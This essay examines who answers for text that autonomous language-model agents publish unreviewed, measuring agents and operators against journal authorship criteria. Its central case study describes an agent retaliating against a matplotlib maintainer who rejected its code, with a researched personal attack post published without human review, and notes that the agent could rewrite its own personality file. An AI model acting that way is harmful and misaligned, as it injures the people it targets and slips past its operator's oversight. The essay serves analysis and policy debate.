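# Who is the author of record when an autonomous agent publishes

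## What authorship commits a person to in academic and medical publishing

In academic and medical publishing, authorship means naming the people who made a piece of work and who will answer for it. Their names at the head of an article form its byline. Journals have rules about who may appear there, written on the assumption that a person reads the text before it is published. Software agents built on language models now publish text that no person has read first. Journal editors wrote most of their rules without such agents in mind, but they had seen many papers that listed people who had done little of the work, so the rules are unusually detailed about what a name on a text commits someone to.

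### Credit and responsibility

A byline gives credit and assigns responsibility. In *When Authorship Fails*, Rennie and colleagues (1997) write that researchers use published articles to establish that they made a finding first, and that universities use those articles to decide promotions. They also argue that because publication depends on trust, authors must meet standards of honesty, completeness and fairness, and be accountable for what they state.

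The people who do research usually also take credit for it and answer questions about it, so nobody has reason to separate credit from responsibility. That changed in the 1980s with the cases of John Darsee and Robert Slutsky, two American medical researchers who published fraudulent papers. Colleagues who had done little or none of the research had accepted places on the bylines, and their names helped to get the papers published. Some of these colleagues had been content to take the credit but disowned the papers when other people began to ask questions, according to *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?*. The journals' editors had assumed that everyone listed on a paper was prepared to stand behind the work.

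An author can also receive credit without responsibility when no one has done anything wrong. *Authorship and contributorship*, the policy of the British medical publisher BMJ, allows a researcher who dies before publication to be an author, even though they cannot approve the final version. BMJ does not let that author hold roles that involve dealing with questions about the article, and asks the living authors to take them over.

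*Answerability* here refers to responsibility in this sense, which means being able to explain a text, respond to challenges, correct or withdraw it, and bear consequences for it. Someone who can do none of these things can still receive credit.

### The four ICMJE criteria

The best-known test of authorship in medicine comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors who issue shared recommendations for medical journals. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets four criteria:

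1. "Substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work", or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. "Drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content."
3. "Final approval of the version to be published."
4. "Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which means making sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it get a proper investigation and an answer.

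An author has to meet all four ICMJE criteria, and anyone who meets all four must be listed as an author. ICMJE also says that everyone who made a substantial contribution should get the chance to take part in drafting, reviewing and approving the manuscript. Otherwise, a senior researcher could keep a junior one off the byline by never showing them the draft.

The researchers decide among themselves who qualifies as an author. If they cannot agree, ICMJE refers the dispute to the institution where they did the work, not to the journal's editor. A journal therefore takes a byline largely on trust.

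Under the accountability criterion, ICMJE expects each author to answer for their own part of the paper, to be able to say which co-author is responsible for which other part, and to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' work. No author has to know everything about a paper with twenty authors. The approval criterion is narrower and stricter. It concerns only the version that the journal will print, and on an ordinary reading nobody can approve that version until it exists.

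One word in the list has changed since the 2019 version, which BMJ quotes, from "revising" to "reviewing". Someone who had not drafted the article used to have to work on its text, but now a critical reading seems to be enough, even if the reader changes nothing. ICMJE (2026) last updated its recommendations in January, adding a section on the use of AI in publishing, but its list of changes does not include the four criteria.

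People who meet fewer than four of the ICMJE criteria are listed in the acknowledgments, with a note of what they did. Raising money, generally supervising a research group, or helping with writing, editing or proofreading is not enough to make someone an author. The rules can therefore exclude someone who wrote many of the article's sentences and include someone who wrote none. ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone acknowledged, because readers may assume that these people endorse the paper's conclusions.

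### The other roles on a paper

A *contributor* is anyone who had a material part in the work, whether or not they are an author. BMJ lists the authors in the byline and describes at the end of the article who did what in planning, conducting and reporting the research.

The *corresponding author* deals with the journal from submission onwards, and should remain available after publication to respond to critiques and data requests. The *guarantor* accepts full responsibility for the finished work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. BMJ asks for a named guarantor on every article. The same person often fills both roles, but handling correspondence is a much smaller commitment than guaranteeing the article.

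Two more terms describe misleading bylines. *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors*, a 1998 survey of medical journals, uses them in their still usual sense. A *ghost author* did substantial work on a text but is not named in the byline. A *guest author* (also called an honorary or gift author) is named without having done enough to qualify, like the colleagues of Darsee and Slutsky. A paper can have both, as when a drug company's hired writer drafts an article and a professor signs it.

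In exceptional cases, such as to protect a whistleblower, BMJ will print "anonymous" in place of an author's name. The editor must still know who the author is, so that someone can answer questions about the work.

### Agents and how they come to publish

Here, an *agent* is a language model connected to tools and accounts so that it can act, and publish, without a person approving each step. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets the agent up, gives it instructions and accounts, and can stop it. The *developer* is the company that trained the model the agent runs on. The developer is often not the operator, and may not know what a particular operator has told an agent to do.

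To publish, an agent needs only an account it can write to, such as one on a blog, social network or code repository, and something to set it going. OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers, is a typical example. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A gateway manages the connections and tools, and text files called skills tell the model how to do particular jobs. A scheduler, the "heartbeat", has the agent work through a checklist every 30 minutes by default. If the checklist includes writing a post, the agent writes one and puts it online.

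Moltbook, a social network for agents, relies on that checklist. A human verifies a new agent by email and with a post on X. The agent then fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server every half hour and follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 posts by some 120,000 agents over 40 days in early 2026, and they describe human oversight of the agents as minimal. Whoever edits the file on the server can change what all these agents do. After a redesign at the beginning of March, daily posts fell by half. By then, an operator who had agreed to the arrangement in January was running an agent on instructions that someone else had written after that agreement.

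Some of the posts gave away access keys and login tokens, and an operator who read them first would presumably have held them back. Volume alone does not explain why operators let them through, since agents averaged about eleven posts each in 40 days, few enough for anyone to read, though a minority posted far more. Other set-ups run faster. In the experiment behind *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers scheduled a Moltbook session for each agent every 20 minutes, and each agent completed about 400 sessions in a week. A person would have had to stay up all night to check every reply before it went out.

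An agent can also keep a blog. The operator of an agent named MJ Rathbun assigned it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. In an account reproduced on the website Longterm Wiki, the operator describes telling the agent to create a website and to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything else, including its work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The operator gave it "very little guidance" day to day. One post on the agent's site, *Afternoon Ops* (2026), reads like a programmer's work diary and lists MJ Rathbun under the heading "Author". That byline does not identify a person. The post also mentions plans to add a comments system, so readers apparently had no way to post objections on the site.

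### Edited, approved and unread text

Text from a language model can reach the public in three ways, and the authorship rules bear on each of them differently.

If a researcher asks a chatbot for a draft paragraph, rewrites it, checks the facts and puts it into a paper, the researcher has revised and approved the text. Journals treat the chatbot as a writing aid whose use the authors have to disclose.

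A person may read the text and approve it without changing anything. They are less involved than if they had edited it, but they have an actual text to judge, and under ICMJE's present wording a critical reading can count. The value of the approval depends on that reading, since a person can approve a post without opening it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents into five levels according to the user's role. The user is an "approver" at the fourth level, where they ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by people who have stopped paying attention.

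Text that nobody reads before it is public is *unreviewed text*, and everything that follows is about this kind. It corresponds most closely to the fifth level of Feng and colleagues, where the user is an "observer" who can look at activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise steer the agent. (They use "operator" for a user who stays in charge throughout, which is nearly the opposite of the operator as defined above.) The operator of such an agent may well read a post an hour later and delete it, but other people could read it in the meantime. The operator gave a *standing approval*, which is permission in advance for a class of texts, such as a daily post about the agent's work. ICMJE's approval criterion requires approval of a particular version, and it is far from obvious that a standing approval meets it.

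Real agents are not always easy to place on one side of the line. An agent at the approver level asks for permission before "consequential actions", but Feng and colleagues point out that it can be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential. If an operator has an agent ask before it spends money but does not think to include blog posts, the agent will publish unreviewed text while the operator sincerely believes the agent is supervised.

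Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. A very capable agent can still be required to wait for a person's consent before each action. If that is right, an agent can publish unreviewed work because somebody set it up that way or neglected to require review, not simply because models have improved.

### The author of record, and copyright

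The word "author" is ambiguous for unreviewed text, because the software that wrote the text may not be the party that answers for it. *Author of record* here means the person or body publicly named as answering for a text, whether or not they wrote it. A journal article's byline lists its authors of record. A blog post with only an agent's name on it may have no author of record, unless an agent can itself be answerable. People disagree about who should be the author of record in that case.

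Copyright law uses "author" for a separate question, which is who first owns a work. An employer can count as the author of what its staff write, and a text that nobody owns may still be false and need correcting. In the United States, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrightable work must have a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), purely AI-generated material gets no copyright, and writing prompts alone does not give a person enough control over the output to be its author. How much human input is enough is still disputed. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) describes a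 case on that point, which was before a federal court in July 2026, over a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney.

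## An agent that published an attack on a software maintainer in February 2026

MJ Rathbun, the agent listed under "Author" in its own work diary, became widely known in February 2026, when it published an attack that named Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had turned down its code. The agent's operator later said that nobody had read the attack before it went online. Shambaugh wrote four posts about the case as it unfolded, and much of what is known comes from those posts and the agent's own site.

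### The rejected code

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, one of the people who decide which changes go into the project. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes a surge of poor contributions made with AI tools, which volunteers had to review. Matplotlib had responded by requiring that any new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

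The agent's GitHub account dated from January 31, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a timeline from February 13. The agent shared its name with Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who described more than a thousand species of crustaceans, apparently as a play on OpenClaw's lobster branding. The agent's page *About MJ Rathbun* introduces "a scientific programmer with a profound expertise" in several languages and mentions no human behind the site. When someone asked on GitHub, though, the agent replied that it was an AI assistant running on OpenClaw.

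On February 10 the agent sent matplotlib a small change to three files that replaced one function with a faster equivalent. In the agent's own test, the operation took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, or 36% less time. The task was labeled "Good first issue", which matplotlib uses for easy jobs that help new programmers learn how the project works. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and he spent longer writing it up for a newcomer than it would have taken him to make the change.

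He closed the agent's request with a note that the task was for human contributors. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, added that the project expected "the person who runs the agent to review the code". Matplotlib was therefore already asking operators to read at least the code their agents submitted. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up varied too much from machine to machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

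### The attack and the apology

About 30 to 40 minutes after Shambaugh closed the request, by Longterm Wiki's estimate, the agent published a post of some 1,100 words on its site, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched his GitHub record and found at least seven speed improvements of his own that matplotlib had accepted. One of them saved 25%, less than the agent's 36%, and the agent presented this as hypocrisy. It attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple", and claimed that he feared software would replace him and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It also used personal information it had found elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this". Shambaugh says that the post ignored the context of his decision and presented invented details as fact.

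The agent then commented on the matplotlib page where the maintainer had closed its request, linking to the attack. Willison (2026) reproduces the comment in a note on *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The comment ends, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Readers gave it 245 thumbs down and 7 thumbs up.

Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post that followed on the same date, February 11, is laid out like a work report, with headings for what the agent did, what it learned and what it planned next. It lists the commands the agent used to "research the target". Under "Counterattack", the agent records that it wrote a "scathing blog post" and made it "a permanent public record". One of the lessons it lists is "Research is weaponizable". The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and to document further incidents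 in support of "AI contributor rights".

According to one entry, the agent's first comment on the matplotlib page contained a faulty link, so the agent deleted the comment and reposted it with the right address. The agent was able to notice an error in something it had published and withdraw it, although this error was a technical one.

Later on February 11, according to Longterm Wiki, the agent published a third post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". It acknowledged that it had broken the project's code of conduct, and on the matplotlib page it called its earlier response "inappropriate and personal". It then kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the work.

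Shambaugh published his first account on February 12. He asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and say which model it used and what its personality file contained. The story spread quickly to news outlets, including Ars Technica, which attributed quotations to him that he had never written. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These were more common where someone had linked directly to the agent's site than where readers had started from his account or the full discussion on GitHub. This is a rough impression, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some people who read it on its own.

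### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in a post on the agent's site. In the statement, which Shambaugh quotes at length, the operator called the bug-fixing project "a kind of social experiment". The agent ran on a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and had its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

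The operator had told the agent to "blog frequently" about its work, giving the reason that reading the blog was easier than receiving messages from the agent. The blog therefore served partly as a report to the operator, who expected to read each post after it was public. The operator had thus approved posts about the agent's work in advance. It is debatable whether that approval covered a post about a person who had rejected the work, since the operator had also asked the agent to "document engagement on GitHub".

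The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent had been consulting the operator before answering at least some of these comments, and the operator told it to stop. In the scheme of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, this moved the operator from approver towards observer.

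The operator denied telling the agent to go after Shambaugh and wrote, "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting". Between these two statements is the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which almost certainly lacks a "not", since it contradicts the rest of the statement. When the agent later passed on the angry reactions to its post, the operator answered "you should act more professional" and, by this account, said nothing more.

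The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology from the statement: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." By then Shambaugh had described the harm in public several times. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

### The personality file

An OpenClaw agent starts each session with no memory of the last one and reads a set of text files to pick up where it left off. One of them, SOUL.md, describes its character. The operator published MJ Rathbun's version, which opens by calling the agent important and "a scientific programming God!" Later instructions are to "have strong opinions" and to "call things out". Two lines look especially relevant to the attack. One, headed "Don't stand down", instructs the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and to push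 back when necessary. The other is an instruction to "Champion Free Speech".

The file doesn't mention retaliation, and parts of it discourage hostility. It includes the phrase "charm over cruelty", and the section headed "The Only Real Rule" begins "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the document is. People who want a model to behave badly usually have to use elaborate prompts to get around its safety training, and he found no sign of that here.

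The file ends: "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." OpenClaw's standard version contains the same invitation, so the operator did not have to choose it. The agent could rewrite the description of its character and act on the new version in its next session. Another line required it to tell the user about any change, but the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or given their current wording. The operator also said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it would have read other agents' posts.

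Shambaugh leaves open who wrote the file. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment", while others read like a model's prose. The agent published most of the file in a later post and said of it, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

### Whether the agent acted on its own

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or expected it and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand. He based these figures on his judgment of the evidence rather than a calculation.

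Part of that evidence comes from the account's activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh charted using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann. He found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch, and the apology fell within it too. The posts, of around a thousand words each, also appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that no operator ordered the attack, because a one-line message to the agent would not have appeared in the GitHub data.

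The writing style also suggests that the operator did not write the attack. The agent's posts have the dashes, bold type and lists typical of a language model, whereas the operator's statement wanders and contains spelling mistakes. The statement also has curly apostrophes, which suggest a word processor, while the agent's posts have straight ones. But the style doesn't show who asked for the attack, because a model's prose looks much the same whoever prompts it.

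Shambaugh also points to how the agent and its operator behaved. Someone who wanted to cause trouble would probably have gone on to other targets rather than have the agent apologise. They would also have had little reason to expect a dispute over a minor code change to attract so much attention. The attack stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was managing the site.

The main argument that the operator directed the attack is that outsiders can check very little. The operator is anonymous, had an obvious interest in playing down their own part, and could have invented the personality file. They could also have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours. They may also have had a financial motive, since someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story starting to spread widely, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were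 more likely to be responsible. Willison, writing before the operator came forward, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that it is "trivial" to prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

Shambaugh cites two pieces of evidence that a human may have been posing as an agent. There had been no earlier attack of this kind, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He adds that the study may have included people who merely prompted their agents in that figure.

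The messages between operator and agent, the agent's logs, and the past versions of SOUL.md would settle the matter. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, but the operator gave only the finished text and admitted not knowing when important lines changed. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied several lines, the agent added or altered others, and the operator kept "a loose eye on it".

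He argues that the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the public, because personal attacks have become easy to produce either way. The degree of autonomy matters more for authorship. If the operator read the attack and let it through, a person approved that text. An operator who only asked for an attack would have shaped its content without reviewing the text.

### The facts that bear on authorship

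A language model very probably wrote the text of the attack, but outsiders cannot tell which one because the operator switched between several. The operator says no person read the post before the agent published it.

The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, and had enough access to the site to publish a statement there. Matplotlib's maintainers could close the agent's request and lock the discussion, which they did after more than 180 comments, but they had no control over the agent's blog. GitHub hosted the agent's account and its site, so it could presumably have taken them down. Shambaugh points out that no central body can switch off OpenClaw agents, since they run on personal computers and use a mix of commercial and freely available models.

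Nobody could find the operator through the byline. The Register, a technology news site, wrote to an email address linked to the account and got no answer. In one GitHub comment, the agent named its deployer as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", its own name and username. Shambaugh later found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. The operator remained anonymous even after coming forward.

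The agent apologised, but Shambaugh did most of the work of correcting the record. He spent hours drafting his first reply on the day the attack appeared. He says he was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed much of his personal information from the internet.

Longterm Wiki's timeline lists the attack as "removed or renamed" after the apology. Shambaugh, who wrote later and had more reason to check, says it stayed online. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. By the time he published the operator's statement, the account was no longer active.

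## The journals' view that only a person can be an author

The post that the agent MJ Rathbun published about Scott Shambaugh had no author under the rules of medical journals. Journal editors do not accept a language model as an author, and they expect a human author to have read and approved the text, which the agent's operator had not done. These rules don't apply to blogs, but to write them the editors had to work out what makes someone able to answer for a text, and that reasoning applies wherever the text appears.

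### The editors' rules on AI

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several scientific papers listed it as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on ethical standards, responded in February 2023. COPE (2023) holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It also isn't a legal entity, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The human authors are "fully responsible" for the whole manuscript, including any part that a tool produced. The American Mathematical Society has adopted the same statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so the rule also applies outside medicine.

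Writing for the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*, Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) measured chatbots against the four ICMJE criteria. They conclude that chatbots fail the approval and accountability criteria in particular. They add that a chatbot has no affiliation independent of its developer, and they ask authors who generate new text with a chatbot to specify every prompt they used. For the post about Shambaugh, that would have meant printing a personality file and the instruction to "blog frequently". By the operator's account, the prompts included nothing about Shambaugh.

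ICMJE added a section on AI in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to "list or cite" AI as an author, which rules it out of both the byline and the references. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, this is because AI tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Humans are therefore responsible for any submitted material that AI helped to produce, and should "carefully review and edit" what it generates. Hiding the use of AI may count as misconduct.

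ICMJE has no separate rule for AI text that nobody reviewed. It assumes that a person will always review the output before submitting it.

### The case for requiring a responsible author

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) give the fullest recent defence of these rules in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. They accept that agents can now do much of a scientist's work, but argue that this doesn't make the agents authors.

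Resnik and colleagues base their argument on the difference between causing something and being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage, but we don't blame the child, who cannot yet act on moral principles. We may blame the parent, who had a duty to supervise. In their view, a person is morally responsible for an act only if that person caused it, is a moral agent and had a relevant duty. They think an autonomous agent can cause a text to exist but does not understand duties and has no inner motivation to fulfil them.

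They apply the same reasoning to approval. An author who approves a paper consents to its publication under their name, and only someone who can make an informed choice based on their own values can give valid consent. If this is right, an agent fails the approval and accountability criteria for the same reason.

Science needs responsible authors because things go wrong after publication. Other researchers may fail to reproduce a result or suspect that someone fabricated an image, and a regulator may already have approved a medical product based on the data. Resnik and colleagues compare an agent to a car's fuel pump. When a pump fails, the owner repairs or replaces it, and blaming it would be pointless. They want researchers to name the agent in the methods section, as they would a microscope, so that readers can judge how far to trust the results.

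A byline may also mislead readers about what produced a text. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that people tend to experience a model's output as if someone with intentions had produced it, even when they don't believe this. Putting the agent's name under the heading "Author", as on MJ Rathbun's site, strengthens that impression. An article on AIhub argues that calling a system's ability to work independently "moral agency" also gives people a way to deflect responsibility.

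### The four criteria applied to an agent

An agent can probably meet ICMJE's first criterion, a substantial contribution to the work. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, built a system of cooperating agents that designed three psychology studies on visual memory and mental imagery. The system collected data online from 288 people, wrote the analysis code in sessions of more than eight hours, and produced finished manuscripts. A study took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, plus about $4,500 in payments to participants. Several of the researchers work for the company that owns the system, and they chose the field and supplied established experimental tasks, so the system did not conceive the research entirely on its own. They also found its theoretical interpretation limited. Still, a graduate student who had done as much would have a strong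 claim to authorship.

MJ Rathbun contributed a larger share of its post. According to its operator, the agent chose the subject, did the research and built the argument itself. The argument was unfair, but ICMJE's contribution criterion concerns how much someone did, so a human who had written the same post would have met it.

The drafting criterion is easier still. Both MJ Rathbun and the system that Wehr and colleagues built wrote complete texts.

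Whether an agent can give final approval is harder to judge. An agent that finishes a post and puts it online has mechanically selected that version for publication. It has also processed the exact words, which its operator has not. WAME's editors and Resnik and colleagues would reply that selecting a version is not the same as consenting to it. The agent might therefore meet the requirement if approval means checking the text, but not if it means making a commitment.

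The agent fails the accountability criterion, which requires an author to agree to answer for the work. An agent can write that it agrees, but nobody can hold it to that agreement. It has no money or job to lose, and its operator can delete it at any time. Once MJ Rathbun's GitHub account became inactive, nobody could ask the agent about the attack there.

### The four criteria applied to an operator who has not read the text

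An operator who gives an agent a detailed research question and a method has helped to design the work. MJ Rathbun's operator set up a bug-fixing project, supplied at least part of a personality file and asked for blog posts. These steps made the attack possible and influenced its tone, but they look more like the general supervision that ICMJE considers insufficient for authorship.

The operator fails the drafting criterion because they neither wrote the text nor read it critically. They also fail the final approval criterion, because a standing approval covers the kind of post they expect, not the version the agent publishes. The attack on Shambaugh shows how far the two can differ.

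Accountability is the only criterion an operator can meet without reading anything in advance. An operator can promise to investigate complaints, then correct or delete the post. MJ Rathbun's operator made no such promise and stayed anonymous, but another operator could have put a name and address on the site from the start.

ICMJE requires each author to meet all four criteria, so an agent that supplies the draft and an operator who supplies the accountability cannot be combined into one author. The restriction makes sense because someone who answers for a text they have never read can pass on complaints and pay for damage, but cannot explain why the text makes a particular claim. Unreviewed text therefore has no qualified author, even if the agent is capable and the operator is willing to answer for it.

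### Refusing the text or calling it authorless

Resnik and colleagues discuss the "no eligible authors" problem, in which an agent does nearly all the research and the humans do too little to qualify. They still wouldn't make the agent an author, and say humans should take a larger part from the beginning. Humans who haven't done so may be able to contribute something valuable afterwards by auditing the data, offering a different interpretation or repeating the experiment, though Resnik and colleagues consider this "less than ideal". Until a person has done enough to qualify, a journal following their advice would have no author to list and should not publish the paper.

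How much a person has to add is disputed. Under ICMJE's wording, a critical reading can satisfy the drafting criterion. Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that authorship depends on whether the person's own reasons shaped the work as it developed, so having the final say over which version to use is not enough. An operator who read each post and pressed "publish" might meet ICMJE's drafting and approval criteria and still not be an author in Cao's sense.

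The other conclusion is that the text is a work without an author. People often define artifacts, such as tools, buildings and books, as intentional products of human activity, which suggests that every artifact has an author. Irmak (2024) argues that generative AI has produced artifacts that have no author. That description fits MJ Rathbun's post fairly well, and it avoids treating either the agent or the operator as the author, a role that fits neither.

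However, this view only deals with where the text came from. A tile that falls off a roof has no author, but the building's owner may have to pay for the damage. Similarly, someone can accept that nobody authored the attack on Shambaugh and still think that the operator should have taken it down. Refusing to publish is a more practical response, but it requires an editor, and MJ Rathbun published without one.

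### The responsibility gap

If no author qualifies, it may also be true that nobody is fully responsible. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) argue this in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*. Suppose an agent makes a serious error and researchers publish it. The agent is not accountable, because it isn't a moral agent. The humans who were meant to check its work may not be fully responsible either, if they had too little training, didn't know the system's limitations, or faced results too complicated for any person to verify. Hosseini and colleagues compare them to people who crash a Tesla while using its driving assistance. This "responsibility gap" becomes more serious when officials base decisions about public health or agriculture on the finding.

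This argument works only if the humans have some excuse, and MJ Rathbun's operator had little. A post of 1,100 words takes about five minutes to read, and noticing that it attacks a named person takes no special training. The operator had also told the agent to stop asking before it replied to comments. Nobody took full responsibility for the attack, but it would have been fair to expect the operator to.

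Hosseini and Resnik took a firmer line in the October paper with Pennock. They call it "morally indefensible" to say that nobody is responsible when an agent commits research misconduct, and conclude that the humans using it must be. American federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intent, and Resnik and colleagues think doing research with AI without reviewing the output is reckless. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh, since we don't usually hold a lead researcher fully responsible for a student's misdeeds. They also say such a charge would be unprecedented and would need clearer guidance on the difference between recklessness and negligence.

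The October paper makes the journals' view more plausible, because the view no longer implies that an operator can escape blame by not reading the agent's text. But an operator who doesn't review the text would be responsible for it and still not qualify as its author.

### Human authors who fail the same criteria

In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) agrees that AI systems cannot be answerable, but objects that journals already name many people as authors who cannot answer for their papers. Modern medical research often involves many specialists at different sites. A data analyst on such a project may barely understand the hypothesis, and sometimes not even the lead author can vouch for all the data. In some sciences, researchers rely on computer models that have changed so much over the years that nobody can now account for every part of them.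 Levy concludes that a great many people named as authors in medical journals, including at least some ICMJE member journals, do not meet ICMJE's criteria.

Levy describes three ways to make the rules consistent with practice. Journals could drop accountability, in which case they might have to accept AI systems as authors. They could strictly enforce the current criteria and remove many humans from bylines, perhaps creating an "authorship-lite" for them. Or they could ask each author to be accountable only for their own contribution, which he regards as the smallest change. An AI system would still not qualify under this third option, because it cannot take responsibility even for its own contribution.

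Resnik and colleagues give a partial reply when they discuss how hard it is to tell human from AI writing. Editors have never been able to enforce authorship rules reliably, but that has never made ghost or guest authorship acceptable. This argument holds for people who knowingly break the rules, but it is less convincing for Levy's specialists, who did honest work under rules that nobody in a large project could follow exactly.

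Levy's objection does weaken the idea that an author must answer for a whole paper. It does much less for unreviewed text. In a large medical trial, the analyst can explain the statistics and the doctor at each site can explain how they recruited patients, so a reader with a question can usually find somebody who knows the answer. With a post that only an agent has worked on, there is no such person for any part of it. (Levy's article appeared in a BMJ journal, and it ends with a statement that he is "solely responsible for the overall content as guarantor".)

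### Whether answering for a text requires moral agency

ICMJE's accountability criterion does not mention moral understanding, and an agent with an email account could do some of what it requires. According to Resnik and colleagues, accountability after publication involves sharing data and code, correcting the record, responding to allegations of misconduct, and answering other scientists, the press and the public. The agent MJ Rathbun replied to comments on GitHub, replaced a faulty link and apologised. A more capable agent might rerun an analysis and post a correction overnight, faster than most human authors.

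Levy considers a similarly modest reading of the criterion, which requires only that an author be able to set up procedures for checking the work. He finds it too weak because a research coordinator who had no part in the study could do that as well as anyone.

The stronger requirement has problems too. Resnik and colleagues deny that current agents are moral agents because there isn't enough evidence that they have properties such as consciousness, self-awareness and the capacity for guilt. They acknowledge that this is controversial and that some philosophers set a lower bar. To people who expect agents to become moral agents soon, they reply that an eight-year-old will probably be an adult in ten years but cannot vote now. That is a fair answer about timing, but the journals' rule still depends on a theory of moral agency that many philosophers reject.

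Journals can justify the rule without arguing that an author must be able to feel guilt. A company feels no guilt, but people routinely hold companies to account because a company has a legal identity and property, and a court can order its directors to appear. Resnik and colleagues themselves mention that a company can count as the author of a copyrighted work that it hires people to create. Today's agents have no legal identity, property or directors. An agent can respond to a complaint, but it cannot pay compensation or be barred from a profession.

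An agent that publishes something may not be the same agent by the time a complaint arrives. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent an identification number, and then ask when a system changed by updates and further training is still the same system. This problem already applied to MJ Rathbun. Its operator switched between models from several companies, and the agent could rewrite the file that described its character. Six months after it wrote the attack, the agent might have had little in common with its earlier version except the name.

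So the journals can exclude agents without deciding whether any of them is conscious. This version of their argument is easier to defend, but it might not hold forever, because a legislature could in principle give an agent a legal identity and require it to carry insurance.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the text

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists looked for a way to find one in time proportional to the size of the network without relying on random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on November 23, 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three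 researchers carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

They are almost the opposite of an operator who publishes unread text. They can explain the argument, they approved the final version, and they can answer for it. They are weakest on the contribution criterion, because they say they did not come up with the main ideas. A generous editor might count their verification as analysis. Cao might hesitate, because their reasons shaped the presentation much more than the ideas. But they told readers exactly what the model had done, so nobody who read the statement would wrongly credit them with the discovery. Their arrangement is much easier to defend than the operator's, which suggests that verification and approval matter more to answerability than having the idea.

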